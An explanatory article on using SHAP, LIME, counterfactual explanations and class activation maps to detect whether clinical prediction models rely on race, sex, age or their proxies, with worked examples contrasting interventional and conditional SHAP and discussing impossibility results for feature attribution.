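# Using SHAP, LIME, counterfactual explanations and class activation maps to detect reliance on biased features in clinical AI

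## What does it mean for a clinical model to rely on a biased feature?

Clinical prediction models use a patient's data to estimate the chance that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Doctors and hospitals use these estimates to diagnose patients, choose treatments and allocate scarce resources. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* describes models ranging from statistical formulas with a few variables to machine-learning models with hundreds. It also describes a concern that biased models will lead to unequal decisions and therefore to unequal health. Explanation methods are techniques for finding which parts of the input a prediction depends on. Researchers use them to look for predictions that depend on a patient's race, sex, age or poverty when they should not.

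Two kinds of model matter here. A risk score uses a row from a table, with columns such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results, diagnosis codes and past admissions. Every column has a name, so a person can ask how the model uses "systolic blood pressure" and understand the answer. The other kind is a neural network that analyses an X-ray, a scan, or a photograph of the retina or skin. It passes the pixels through many layers of computation, and the second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examined a chest X-ray network with 1,024 features. The final layer computes a score for each disease as a weighted sum of these features. The features have no names, so nobody can tell by looking whether number 307 tracks fluid in the lung or the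 patient's sex.

Most regulated clinical AI devices use image models. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by the end of 2025, and radiology accounted for 77.5% of those authorised in the last three years. Authorised devices are not necessarily in use, so the count gives little indication of how many patients any of them reaches.

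### Proxies, shortcuts and biased labels

A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as race, sex, age or disability, for which treating people differently without justification is unlawful or widely considered wrong. If a sepsis alarm went off later for women than for equally ill men, the protected characteristic would be sex.

A proxy is an input, or a pattern in an image, that carries information about a protected characteristic and can stand in for it. For example, skin colour affects the readings of a pulse oximeter, the finger clip that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, so those readings can carry information about race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) took intensive-care patients from 208 US hospitals and matched 844 Black patients with 844 white patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. They trained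 models to predict each patient's recorded race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation alone. The best model reached an AUC of 0.74. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random member of one class (here, Black patients) above a random member of the other (white patients); 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When blood pressure was left out and the only oxygen readings came from the finger clip, the AUC was 0.72. When oxygen was measured through a line in an artery instead, the AUC fell to 0.60. Much of the racial information therefore came from the measuring device.

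A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease, so it fails where the association is absent. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain. A network can score well by detecting drains, but it will then miss the untreated patients who most need the diagnosis. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists other cases from the literature, including surgical ink on skin photographs, text markers on X-rays and the type of scanner. None of these cues is a protected characteristic, but sex or age can also serve as a shortcut, for example if most of the diseased patients in the training data are old.

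Label bias is systematic error in the outcome that a model learns to predict. The University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data helps prevent AI from amplifying racial disparity* reports that emergency department testing rates were up to 4.5% higher for white patients than for Black patients with the same age, sex, complaint and urgency score. Trenton Chang, who presented the research, said that AI developers commonly assume untested patients are healthy. Some sick Black patients are therefore labeled healthy in the training data, and a model that fits those data perfectly will underestimate illness in Black patients.

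Label bias also means that a feature can be informative by every measure a developer would normally check and still worsen predictions of the true outcome. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) compared models with and without a given input, both trained on a flawed label. Suppose that, among people who are alike on the other inputs, that input is positively correlated with the recorded outcome and negatively correlated with the true one. They proved that, for models linear in that input, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome but worsens predictions of the recorded one.

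### Why deleting race or sex does not remove it

Dropping the protected characteristic from the inputs is known as "fairness through unawareness". *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* calls this policy ineffective because race correlates with postcode, income and predisposition to disease, all of which stay in the data. The vital-signs result shows the same problem with inputs that no intensive-care model could do without. Images have no race column to delete, and networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray even though radiologists cannot.

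How much a model's other inputs reveal about race has to be measured, because theoretical estimates have tended to be too high. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, predicted race from the primary-care records of about 5.2 million Americans. Names and addresses were highly informative, with an AUC of 0.893 averaged over racial groups. Adding more than 1,000 further inputs (diagnoses, procedures, insurance, vital signs and so on) raised it only to 0.907. Without names and addresses, the other inputs never predicted race as well as those two alone and left a good deal of uncertainty. Inputs in medical records overlap heavily, whereas the textbook argument that many inputs, each slightly correlated with race, will together reveal it almost with certainty assumes that they are independent signals.

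That is only partly reassuring, because a model can treat groups differently on average without identifying each patient's race. A rough indication of race is enough if using it improves the model's fit to the training data. The signal in the vital-signs study came from differences of about one percentage point in the typical oxygen reading.

### Encoded, used, justified, harmful

A hospital that suspects its chest X-ray model of relying on patients' age can ask four separate questions. Does the model encode age, meaning that someone could read age from its internal features? Does it use age, meaning that its predictions would change if the age information were altered or removed? If so, is the use justified? And does it harm a group of patients? Reports of bias often infer harm from encoding, but the evidence is against this inference.

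Encoding is the easiest to test. Researchers freeze the network, replace its final layer, and train the new layer to predict age, sex or race from the same features. A network must encode an attribute to use it, but Glocker and colleagues showed that it can encode one without using it. Their disease-detection network gave AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for race. A network trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and even one with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. In their example with coloured shapes, the same two features may separate red from blue under one set of weights and circles from squares under another, so a colour classifier can ignore shape entirely even though its features encode shape perfectly.

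To test for use, something has to be changed. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, removed the directions in a network's features that correspond to age and sex, retrained a simple disease classifier on what was left, and measured the loss in AUC. On one set of retinal photographs, three different networks all lost accuracy for glaucoma, cataract and diabetes. For hypertension and for macular degeneration, none of the three lost detectably more than it did when Sharma removed randomly reassigned ages and sexes. The features were the same throughout and encoded age and sex equally well; what differed was the disease. (A small dependence could have escaped the test. Retraining also gives the classifier a chance to make up the loss from other cues, so a zero here does not prove that the original classifier ignored age.)

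Whether a model should use a feature such as sex or skin tone depends on the feature's medical relevance and on where the model will be used. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that ignored sex or skin tone might serve patients worse. But relying on these features also puts atypical patients at risk, such as men with breast cancer or dark-skinned patients with melanoma.

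Models that encode a feature equally well can differ in how much harm they cause, so measuring the encoding alone is not enough to detect harm. Brown and colleagues trained chest X-ray models to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on two versions of one dataset. They balanced age between patients with and without effusion in one version, and made the patients with effusion about 11 years older on average in the other. They then compared models from the two versions that encoded age equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years when a new final layer predicted age. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patients' age in the models trained on the balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the skewed data.

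Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found something similar across characteristics. They measured harm by the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with disease whom a model classifies as healthy. The networks they studied encoded sex more strongly than age or race, yet the underdiagnosis gap between the sexes was close to zero. But for patients under 40, one model's underdiagnosis rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group. Removing the information about age, sex and race that a linear classifier could extract cut this gap to 5.4 points. This is decent evidence that the model's use of demographic information contributed to the gap, although it rests on three training runs, and for patients over 80 the same removal turned a small advantage into a small disadvantage.

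### Where explanation methods fit

An explanation method describes how a trained model's output depends on its inputs, so it is a tool for investigating whether the model uses a feature. It may also hint at whether that use is justified. If a heat map highlights a chest drain, a radiologist can say at once that a drain is not a sign of disease, but that judgement is the radiologist's. Establishing harm would require knowing the patient's true condition and what happened to the patient afterwards, and the method's calculation includes neither.

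Three of the four families in common use produce attributions, numbers that state how much each input or pixel contributed to one prediction.

- SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, giving each a share of the difference between this patient's score and an average score. The shares follow a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for splitting a joint payoff fairly among players.
- LIME makes many altered copies of one patient's record or image and collects the model's score for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those scores, and the weights of the linear model are the explanation.
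- Class activation maps apply to image networks, and colour in the regions that raised the score for a disease. They come from the last convolutional layer, the last stage at which the network still keeps track of position, so they are coarse; the usual version is Grad-CAM.
- A counterfactual explanation is a case close to the original for which the model gives a different prediction, such as the same patient with lower blood pressure and a "low risk" result. In a variant, the attribute counterfactual, a researcher changes one attribute such as sex, holds the rest fixed as far as possible, and checks whether the prediction moves.

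An explanation of one model may not apply to another. Velichkovska and colleagues ran SHAP on models that predicted race from vital signs, and found that the finger-clip oxygen reading was the most influential input. This identifies the reading as a proxy for race, but does not show whether any model that predicts death or sepsis uses it that way.

### Comparing error rates between groups

The standard alternative is a fairness audit, which needs no access to the model's workings. The auditor runs the model on patients whose diagnoses are known, splits them by sex, race or age, and compares how often the model is right in each group.

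AUC alone is a poor basis for comparing a model's performance across groups. It measures how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, but hospitals act on scores above a chosen threshold. If a model adds the same amount to the score of every patient in one group, the ranking and AUC within that group stay the same, but more of its healthy members cross the threshold. Auditors therefore also compare the true positive rate (the share of sick patients the model flags) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients it flags) at one fixed threshold.

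Glocker and colleagues found this pattern in two large US collections of chest X-rays. They set each threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% over all patients. AUC was largely consistent across racial groups, but false positive rates for the label "no finding" were not. A false positive on this label means that a sick patient is classified as clear. The rate among Black patients was 3 percentage points above the target in one collection and 5 points above it in the other.

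For the "no finding" label, the shifts probably came from the mix of patients in the test data rather than from a racial bias the models had learned. Each collection showed largely the same shifts when the researchers tested it with the model trained on the other collection. Black patients in these collections were younger on average and had different rates of disease. Once the researchers had resampled the test sets to even out race, age and disease prevalence, the false positive rates for "no finding" came close to 20% in every group. The gap remained for pleural effusion. The models flagged Black patients less often, whether or not they had the condition, and in one collection they were also worse at distinguishing Black patients who had it from those who didn't. Glocker and colleagues could not establish why. They found no strong evidence that the models used race, and they named errors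 in the diagnostic labels as another possible cause.

An audit of this kind detects a difference in performance but does not identify its cause. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, make the same criticism of the fairness literature in medical imaging, which typically evaluates predictions without identifying the signals behind them. The remedy depends on the cause. Brown and colleagues examined a skin-photograph model that encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. This pattern suggests an age shortcut, but when they trained versions that encoded age more or less strongly, the unfairness did not change systematically, so removing age information would probably not have fixed the model.

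A model can pass an audit and still be biased, because the auditor usually has to count errors against the same kind of label that the model learned from. In the best-known case, an algorithm for allocating extra care used cost as a proxy for need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients, even though the outcomes were biased against Black patients.

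## How do SHAP and LIME divide a prediction among its inputs, and what do they do with a proxy?

SHAP and LIME can point to the inputs behind a prediction, which an audit of error rates cannot. Both work on any model an auditor can run, because the auditor only has to feed it altered records and collect the scores. Proxies are a problem because SHAP has two versions that treat them differently. If a model uses deprivation, a proxy for race, but not race itself, one version gives race no credit and the other gives it some.

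### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised the rule that SHAP uses in 1953. In SHAP the players are the patient's inputs, and the payoff is the model's score. Write d for the number of inputs, and v(S) for the score one would expect knowing only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in S.

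The second bracket is the change in the expected score when input i joins the inputs in S. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when a patient's inputs are revealed one at a time in a random order. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) likewise describe a Shapley value as an expected contribution over random orders of arrival. Suppose a model has three inputs: age, blood pressure and kidney function. Age comes first in a third of the possible orders and last in another third. In the remaining third it comes second, half the time after blood pressure and half after kidney function. The weights for age are therefore 1/3 when S is empty, 1/3 when S contains both other inputs, and 1/6 for each S that contains only one of them.

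In any one order, the changes lead step by step from the score expected when nothing is known to the patient's actual score. The Shapley values must therefore add up to the difference:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average of f

Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% risk of readmission and the average risk is 12%. The SHAP values then sum to 18 percentage points. They might be +20 for past admissions, +5 for poor kidney function and −7 for being young.

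SHAP values therefore depend on whom the auditor compares the patient with. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs. A clinical equivalent would be a model that flags only patients with both diabetes and kidney disease. If the auditor compares a flagged patient with someone who has neither condition, each diagnosis gets half the credit. If the comparison patient has diabetes alone, kidney disease gets all the credit. Both results are correct for the comparison used.

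Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A model with d inputs has 2^d sets of inputs, which is more than a million sets for 20 inputs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. KernelSHAP works on any model and estimates the values from a sample of the sets. TreeSHAP calculates them exactly and quickly by using the structure of decision trees, so it works only on models made of them.

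The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other rule has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total. Players who contribute equally get equal shares. A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing. If two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two. Shapley's proof takes the payoffs v(S) as given, but a clinical model directly supplies only one of them, the score with every input known, so someone has to decide what the score would be with some inputs missing. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that researchers have done this in several ways, with very different results, and concludes that the uniqueness proof cannot justify any one of them.

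### LIME

LIME avoids the question of missing inputs by testing how the model behaves near the patient's own values. Zitnik (2025) describes the procedure in *AIM 2*, a Harvard lecture on medical AI. LIME makes copies of the patient's data with slightly altered values, runs the model on each copy and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a simple linear model to the weighted scores.

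Write xₖ for the k-th copy, wₖ for its closeness weight and β for the list of coefficients. LIME chooses the β that minimises

Σ wₖ ( f(xₖ) − β·xₖ )² + λ‖β‖²

where the sum runs over the copies. The squared term measures how badly the linear model misses the real model's scores, with misses near the patient counting most. The last term penalises large coefficients, and λ sets how strongly. (This is the form that uses a squared penalty; other versions of LIME limit the number of inputs instead.)

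A LIME coefficient is a slope, the change in score per unit change in the input. The coefficients are not shares of the score and need not add up to its difference from the average.

LIME's result depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. Suppose a risk score is flat up to age 65, jumps, and is flat again afterwards. For a patient aged 50, copies aged 45 to 55 all get the same score, so age gets a coefficient of zero. If the copies range from 30 to 80, some fall beyond the jump and age gets a positive coefficient. An auditor looking for age bias could report either result. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, count it as a drawback of LIME that the user must supply both the type of simple model and the definition of closeness.

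Like LIME, the KernelSHAP version of SHAP fits a weighted linear model to altered copies of a record. But each copy keeps some of the patient's values and replaces the others, and its weight depends on how many it keeps. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, proved that with the right weights the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, attribution methods still often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

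### One model, two answers about race

In this example, a model receives two inputs, A and Z. A is 1 if the patient belongs to a protected group, such as a racial minority, and 0 otherwise. Z is 1 if the patient lives in a deprived area and 0 otherwise. The model's score is f = Z, so A has no effect on it. Half of all patients have A = 1. Of these, 80% have Z = 1, compared with 20% of the others, so Z is a proxy for A. Overall, half of all patients have Z = 1.

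For a patient with A = 1 and Z = 1, the score is 1. The average score is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between A and Z. The split depends on how one fills in an input that is treated as unknown.

- Interventional SHAP draws the unknown input from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are. It varies the inputs independently.
- Conditional SHAP draws the unknown input from patients who match on the known inputs. It respects the correlation between them.

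| Known about the patient | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Z = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 1 and Z = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the second row differs. If we know only that A = 1, the interventional version still draws Z from all patients, half of whom have Z = 1. The conditional version draws Z from patients with A = 1, 80% of whom have Z = 1.

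With two inputs, a Shapley value is the average change in the expected score when an input is revealed, taken over both possible orders. In the interventional version, revealing A leaves the expected score unchanged, at 0.5 if A comes first and at 1 if it comes second, so A gets 0. Revealing Z raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1 in either order, so Z gets 0.5.

In the conditional version, revealing A first moves the expected score from 0.5 to 0.8 and revealing it second changes nothing, so A gets (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15. Revealing Z first adds 0.5 and revealing it second adds 0.2, so Z gets (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35.

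An auditor checking whether this model uses race would conclude from the interventional values that it does not. The conditional values for the same model and patient would lead the auditor to conclude that race accounts for 30% of the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

LIME comes down on the interventional side here. If the altered copies vary A and Z independently and there is no penalty, the best linear fit to f = Z is a coefficient of 1 for Z and 0 for A. (If the copies preserve the correlation, a penalty on large coefficients shifts some of the weight from Z to A, because two moderate coefficients incur a smaller penalty than one large one.)

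The 0.15 measures how well A predicts Z. It would rise to 0.25 if everyone with A = 1 lived in a deprived area and nobody else did, and fall to zero if deprivation were equally common in both groups. Every patient with A = 1 gets +0.15 for A, and every patient with A = 0 gets −0.15. A patient with A = 1 who does not live in a deprived area therefore gets +0.15 for A and −0.65 for Z, even though that patient scores 0.

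### Which version is right?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version on causal grounds. Whatever causes deprivation in the world, only the numbers entered into the model can cause its output. To find the effect of one of those numbers, we should set it and leave the others as they would have been. By contrast, conditioning on A = 1 changes what we expect Z to be, and Z changes the score. They use an example like the one above to prove that an input can have a nonzero conditional value even if the model does not depend on it.

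Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing with patient data. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten inputs recorded for 442 patients. The fitting procedure kept only three inputs: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP still gave nonzero values to the other seven, which included age and sex. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it was sensitive to an attribute it ignored.

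Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) take the opposite view in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*. Any method that changes inputs must assign zero importance to a variable the model does not use, so a model without a race column would automatically pass a check for racial bias. This is fairness through unawareness again, and it would clear a model whose developers had deliberately chosen proxies for race. Lenders once did something similar through redlining, refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods.

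Their alternative, cohort Shapley, defines v(S) as the average prediction among real people who match the person of interest on the inputs in S, without changing any inputs. In the example with A and Z, it gives the conditional answer, 0.15 and 0.35. It needs only a list of people and their predictions, so an auditor can use it on a proprietary model they cannot run. Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, using records of 5,278 Black and white defendants in Florida. Race was not an input to COMPAS, but by this measure it raised the predicted outcome for every Black defendant and lowered it for every white one, by averages of 0.067 and 0.101 on a scale from 0 to 1.

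An auditor looking for proxies needs some measure of indirect influence, but a conditional value is a poor one to rely on alone. If the deprivation flag were replaced with a flag for the disease that the model is meant to detect, with the same 80% and 20%, A would still get 0.15, although the model would be doing exactly what a doctor wants. A positive value also doesn't show whether the model uses race (A) directly or indirectly. A gets 0.15 when the model is f = Z, which doesn't use race directly. If the model were f = A, which does, conditional SHAP would give A 0.35 and Z 0.15 for the same patient.

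Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP should depend on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants replace the inputs that SHAP rated most influential with average values. Predicted risk fell much faster with interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP sometimes selected inputs that the model did not use. In the second, they took gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes, because the model used only one gene from each correlated group and left out others that affected the response.

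An audit of a particular model resembles the loan experiment, but Chen and colleagues also see a use for conditional values in detecting bias. They trained a model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index among the inputs to explain, it received substantial credit even though the model had never used it. A sensitive characteristic that a developer had excluded could receive credit in the same way. They add that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find inputs that stand in for an excluded characteristic.

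*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy. Much of the controversy disappears for an auditor who asks separately whether an input is a proxy and whether the model uses it, as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) does. In the example, interventional SHAP shows that the model uses Z and not A, and a count shows that Z is four times as common among patients with A = 1. These two facts are more informative than the single figure of 0.15, which mixes them. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) takes a similar approach within SHAP by splitting the value into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between inputs.

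An auditor can also measure indirect influence without Shapley values. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) describes how to remove a characteristic's influence from the data, including its influence through proxies. The auditor then runs the unchanged model on the edited data and measures how much its accuracy falls.

### Impossible patients and duplicate columns

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between the two versions a catch-22 because each has its own serious defect.

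Interventional SHAP mixes one patient's values with another's, which can produce an impossible patient. Mase and colleagues give the examples of a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic one and a minimum oxygen level above the average. Derived columns cause the same problem, because a record might combine one person's height and weight with a body mass index that doesn't match them. The training data contained no such patients, so the explanation includes extrapolated scores that may have no bearing on real patients.

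A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on a protected characteristic for realistic records but not for the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates. The explanations made the models look fair, and the same trick worked against LIME.

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible patients only if one knows how the inputs vary together, which means estimating up to 2^d distributions for d inputs. Looking up matching patients fails for continuous measurements. If no other patient has exactly the same blood pressure, or the same value of any other input, then fixing any one input leaves only the patient in question. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the first input in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every input the same value. Counting similar patients as matches solves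 this, but the two researchers found that the values then change with the definition of "similar".

The conditional version also depends on which columns the auditor includes. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of an input changes the values of the others, even though no prediction changes. Suppose the record in the example with A and Z contains deprivation twice, as an area flag and as an identical flag in the billing data. A now moves the expected score only if it comes before both copies, which happens in a third of the orders, so its value falls from 0.15 to 0.10. With nine copies it would be 0.03. Medical records rarely contain exact copies, but they often contain inputs that largely repeat one another, as Cheng and colleagues found when they tried to predict race from primary-care data. Including many overlapping columns can therefore make race look unimportant without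 making the model any fairer.

Duplicate features cause a different problem for interventional SHAP. When two columns carry the same information, the trained model may rely on either one. If one column is race and the other is a near-perfect proxy, SHAP may give race all the credit or none, depending on chance in training, even though the two possible models would treat almost every real patient alike.

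Readers of a clinical study therefore need to know which version of SHAP it used, and often have to work this out from the software. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them by varying the inputs independently, so KernelSHAP is in effect interventional. TreeSHAP offers both versions. Kumar and colleagues note that even its conditional version cannot detect an excluded characteristic, because the trees contain no information about variables that were not used to build them. An auditor who runs standard TreeSHAP on a model trained without race will get no attribution for race, however strong the proxies are.

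Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people know what to do with Shapley values. There is no standard procedure for turning them into a statement about how a model behaves. They cite a study of data scientists, many of whom misunderstood what SHAP showed and still used it to judge whether a model was ready for use.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, we cannot safely infer from a large attribution that the prediction would change if the input changed, or from an attribution near zero that it would not. People commonly make both inferences. The paper's medical example is an analysis of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

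Kumar and colleagues had already given a simple case. A model has one input x, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its score is 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, while the average score is 0, so the SHAP value of x is +2. Raising x would lower this person's score, although the positive SHAP value might suggest the opposite.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the prediction minus the reference average. It is linear, in the sense used here, if each input's attribution depends only on that input's own function whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each input. Interventional SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the slope of the score along a straight line from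 a reference input to the patient's input. LIME does not have both, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

They treat the auditor's task as a diagnostic test. The auditor wants to know whether a patient's score would change if one input moved slightly, and has only the attribution to go on. The auditor applies some rule, such as "report dependence if the attribution is larger than 0.05". Sensitivity is the probability that the rule reports dependence when there is some, and specificity is the probability that it reports none when there is none. Both are worst-case figures: they describe the model, among all those under consideration, on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that for every possible rule

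specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An auditor who ignores the model and tosses a coin has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.5. One who always reports dependence has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. In both cases the two values add up to 1, and a rule based on attributions cannot guarantee a higher total. This is the sense in which such a rule is "no better than random guessing". SHAP values are not random numbers, and the rule may still work on a particular model.

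The proof works because SHAP compares the patient with a reference population, so the value depends on how the model scores people who are very different from the patient. For example, two models use only age to score a patient aged 50. Half of the reference population have ages spread evenly from 45 to 55, and the other half are over 70.

- The flat model gives 0.2 to everyone aged 45 to 55, and 0.6 to everyone over 70.
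- The rising model gives 0.1 at age 45, climbs steadily to 0.3 at age 55, and also gives 0.6 to everyone over 70.

Both models give the patient a score of 0.2 and have an average score of 0.4, so age gets an attribution of −0.2 in each. But being two years older would raise this patient's score under the rising model and make no difference under the flat one. If both models' scores for everyone over 70 were lowered to 0.2, the averages would fall to 0.2 and both attributions would become zero, although nothing would have changed near age 50.

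Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the class of models is rich enough, it contains a model that combines any chosen behaviour near the patient with any chosen attribution. This is because one can adjust the model's scores far from the patient until the average gives the chosen attribution. Linearity extends the argument from one input to many. Knowing the attribution therefore does not rule out any behaviour near the patient.

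The −0.2 in the example is still a correct SHAP value, because being 50 rather than over 70 lowers the score in both models. It does not measure how the score responds to a small change in age.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere, such as neural networks of moderate size. Linear models are not flexible enough. Chen and colleagues give the interventional SHAP value for a linear model as the input's coefficient times the input's distance from its average, so an input with a zero coefficient always has a value of zero. A traditional risk score that adds up points for each risk factor is therefore largely safe from this problem. The theorem also doesn't establish whether models trained on real data behave like the ones in the proof.

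Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them clinical. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the model's output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but often did not. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. These results suggest that the problem also affects models that weren't contrived to show it, but the experiment tested only small changes to an input, and many questions about bias concern large ones.

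The proof also assumes inputs that can take many values, such as age or blood pressure, so it does not cover a yes-or-no flag for race. A zero can mislead there too. Suppose race and diabetes are independent flags, each present in half of patients, and a model gives these scores:

| | Diabetes | No diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Other patients | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For a patient in the protected group with diabetes, the interventional SHAP value of race is zero, even though changing the patient's race would change the score from 0.4 to 0.3. Revealing race before diabetes lowers the expected score by 0.05, and revealing it after diabetes raises the score by 0.05, so the two effects cancel. Checking more patients would reveal that the model uses race, since race gets a value of −0.10 for a patient in the protected group who doesn't have diabetes. A zero for one patient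 is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores race, and zeros for every patient would be much stronger evidence.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. They prove that enough queries will show whether a score is sensitive to an input, if there is a limit on how steeply the score can change. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten inputs by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries would detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is better for testing a specific suspicion than for a general search.

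Testing a single flag takes very little computation. If f = Z, an auditor can switch A in every record and see that no score changes, then switch Z and see that every score changes by 1. The auditor must still check separately whether Z is a proxy for A and whether the altered records describe patients who could exist.

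## Can comparing attributions between patient groups reveal bias?

A SHAP value explains one patient's score, but bias against a group is a pattern across many patients, so auditors of models built on patient records combine SHAP values over whole groups. Some look at the SHAP values for race or sex, or compare how strongly each input influences the score in different groups. Others divide the difference in average score between groups into the part due to each input, or train a second model to guess a patient's group from the SHAP values. These methods can give conflicting results for the same model.

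The model f = Z from the previous section shows how comparing attributions between patient groups can reveal bias. In the protected group, 80% of patients live in a deprived area (Z = 1), compared with 20% of other patients. Interventional SHAP gives group membership (A) a value of zero for everyone, and gives Z +0.5 for patients in deprived areas and −0.5 for the rest.

| | Protected group | Other patients |
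|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average SHAP value of A | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute SHAP value of Z | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between Z and its SHAP value | 1 | 1 |
| Average SHAP value of Z, keeping the sign | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The groups' average scores differ by 0.6, entirely because of Z. Of the four SHAP measures in the table, only the signed average differs between the groups.

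### The value given to race or sex

*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) proposes the most direct check, which tests for demographic parity. A model meets this fairness criterion if its scores are statistically independent of group. The paper treats parity as equivalent to an average absolute SHAP value near zero for the protected characteristic. But the model f = Z passes this check with a value of exactly zero, even though its average score is four times as high in one group as in the other.

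*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) shows that a zero attribution for the protected characteristic guarantees demographic parity if the model is linear and its inputs are independent of one another. The guarantee fails when inputs are correlated, as they nearly always are in medical records, and conditional SHAP does not always restore it.

In their counterexample, the score depends on a single input that takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. People with −1 or 1 form the first group, and people with −2 or 2 form the second. Both groups have the same average score, so conditional SHAP gives group membership a value of zero for everyone. But the second group's scores are more spread out. If the score equalled the input and a hospital treated everyone who scored above 1.5, it would treat half of the second group and nobody in the first.

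### Comparing how strongly inputs influence the score

An input's average absolute SHAP value measures how far it moves scores in either direction. The correlation between an input and its SHAP value shows whether higher values of the input raise or lower the score. Comparing these two measures between groups can reveal that a model applies different rules to different patients, for example by using blood pressure in men but ignoring it in women. With a proxy, however, the model applies one rule to everybody, and the groups get different scores because they have different values of the input.

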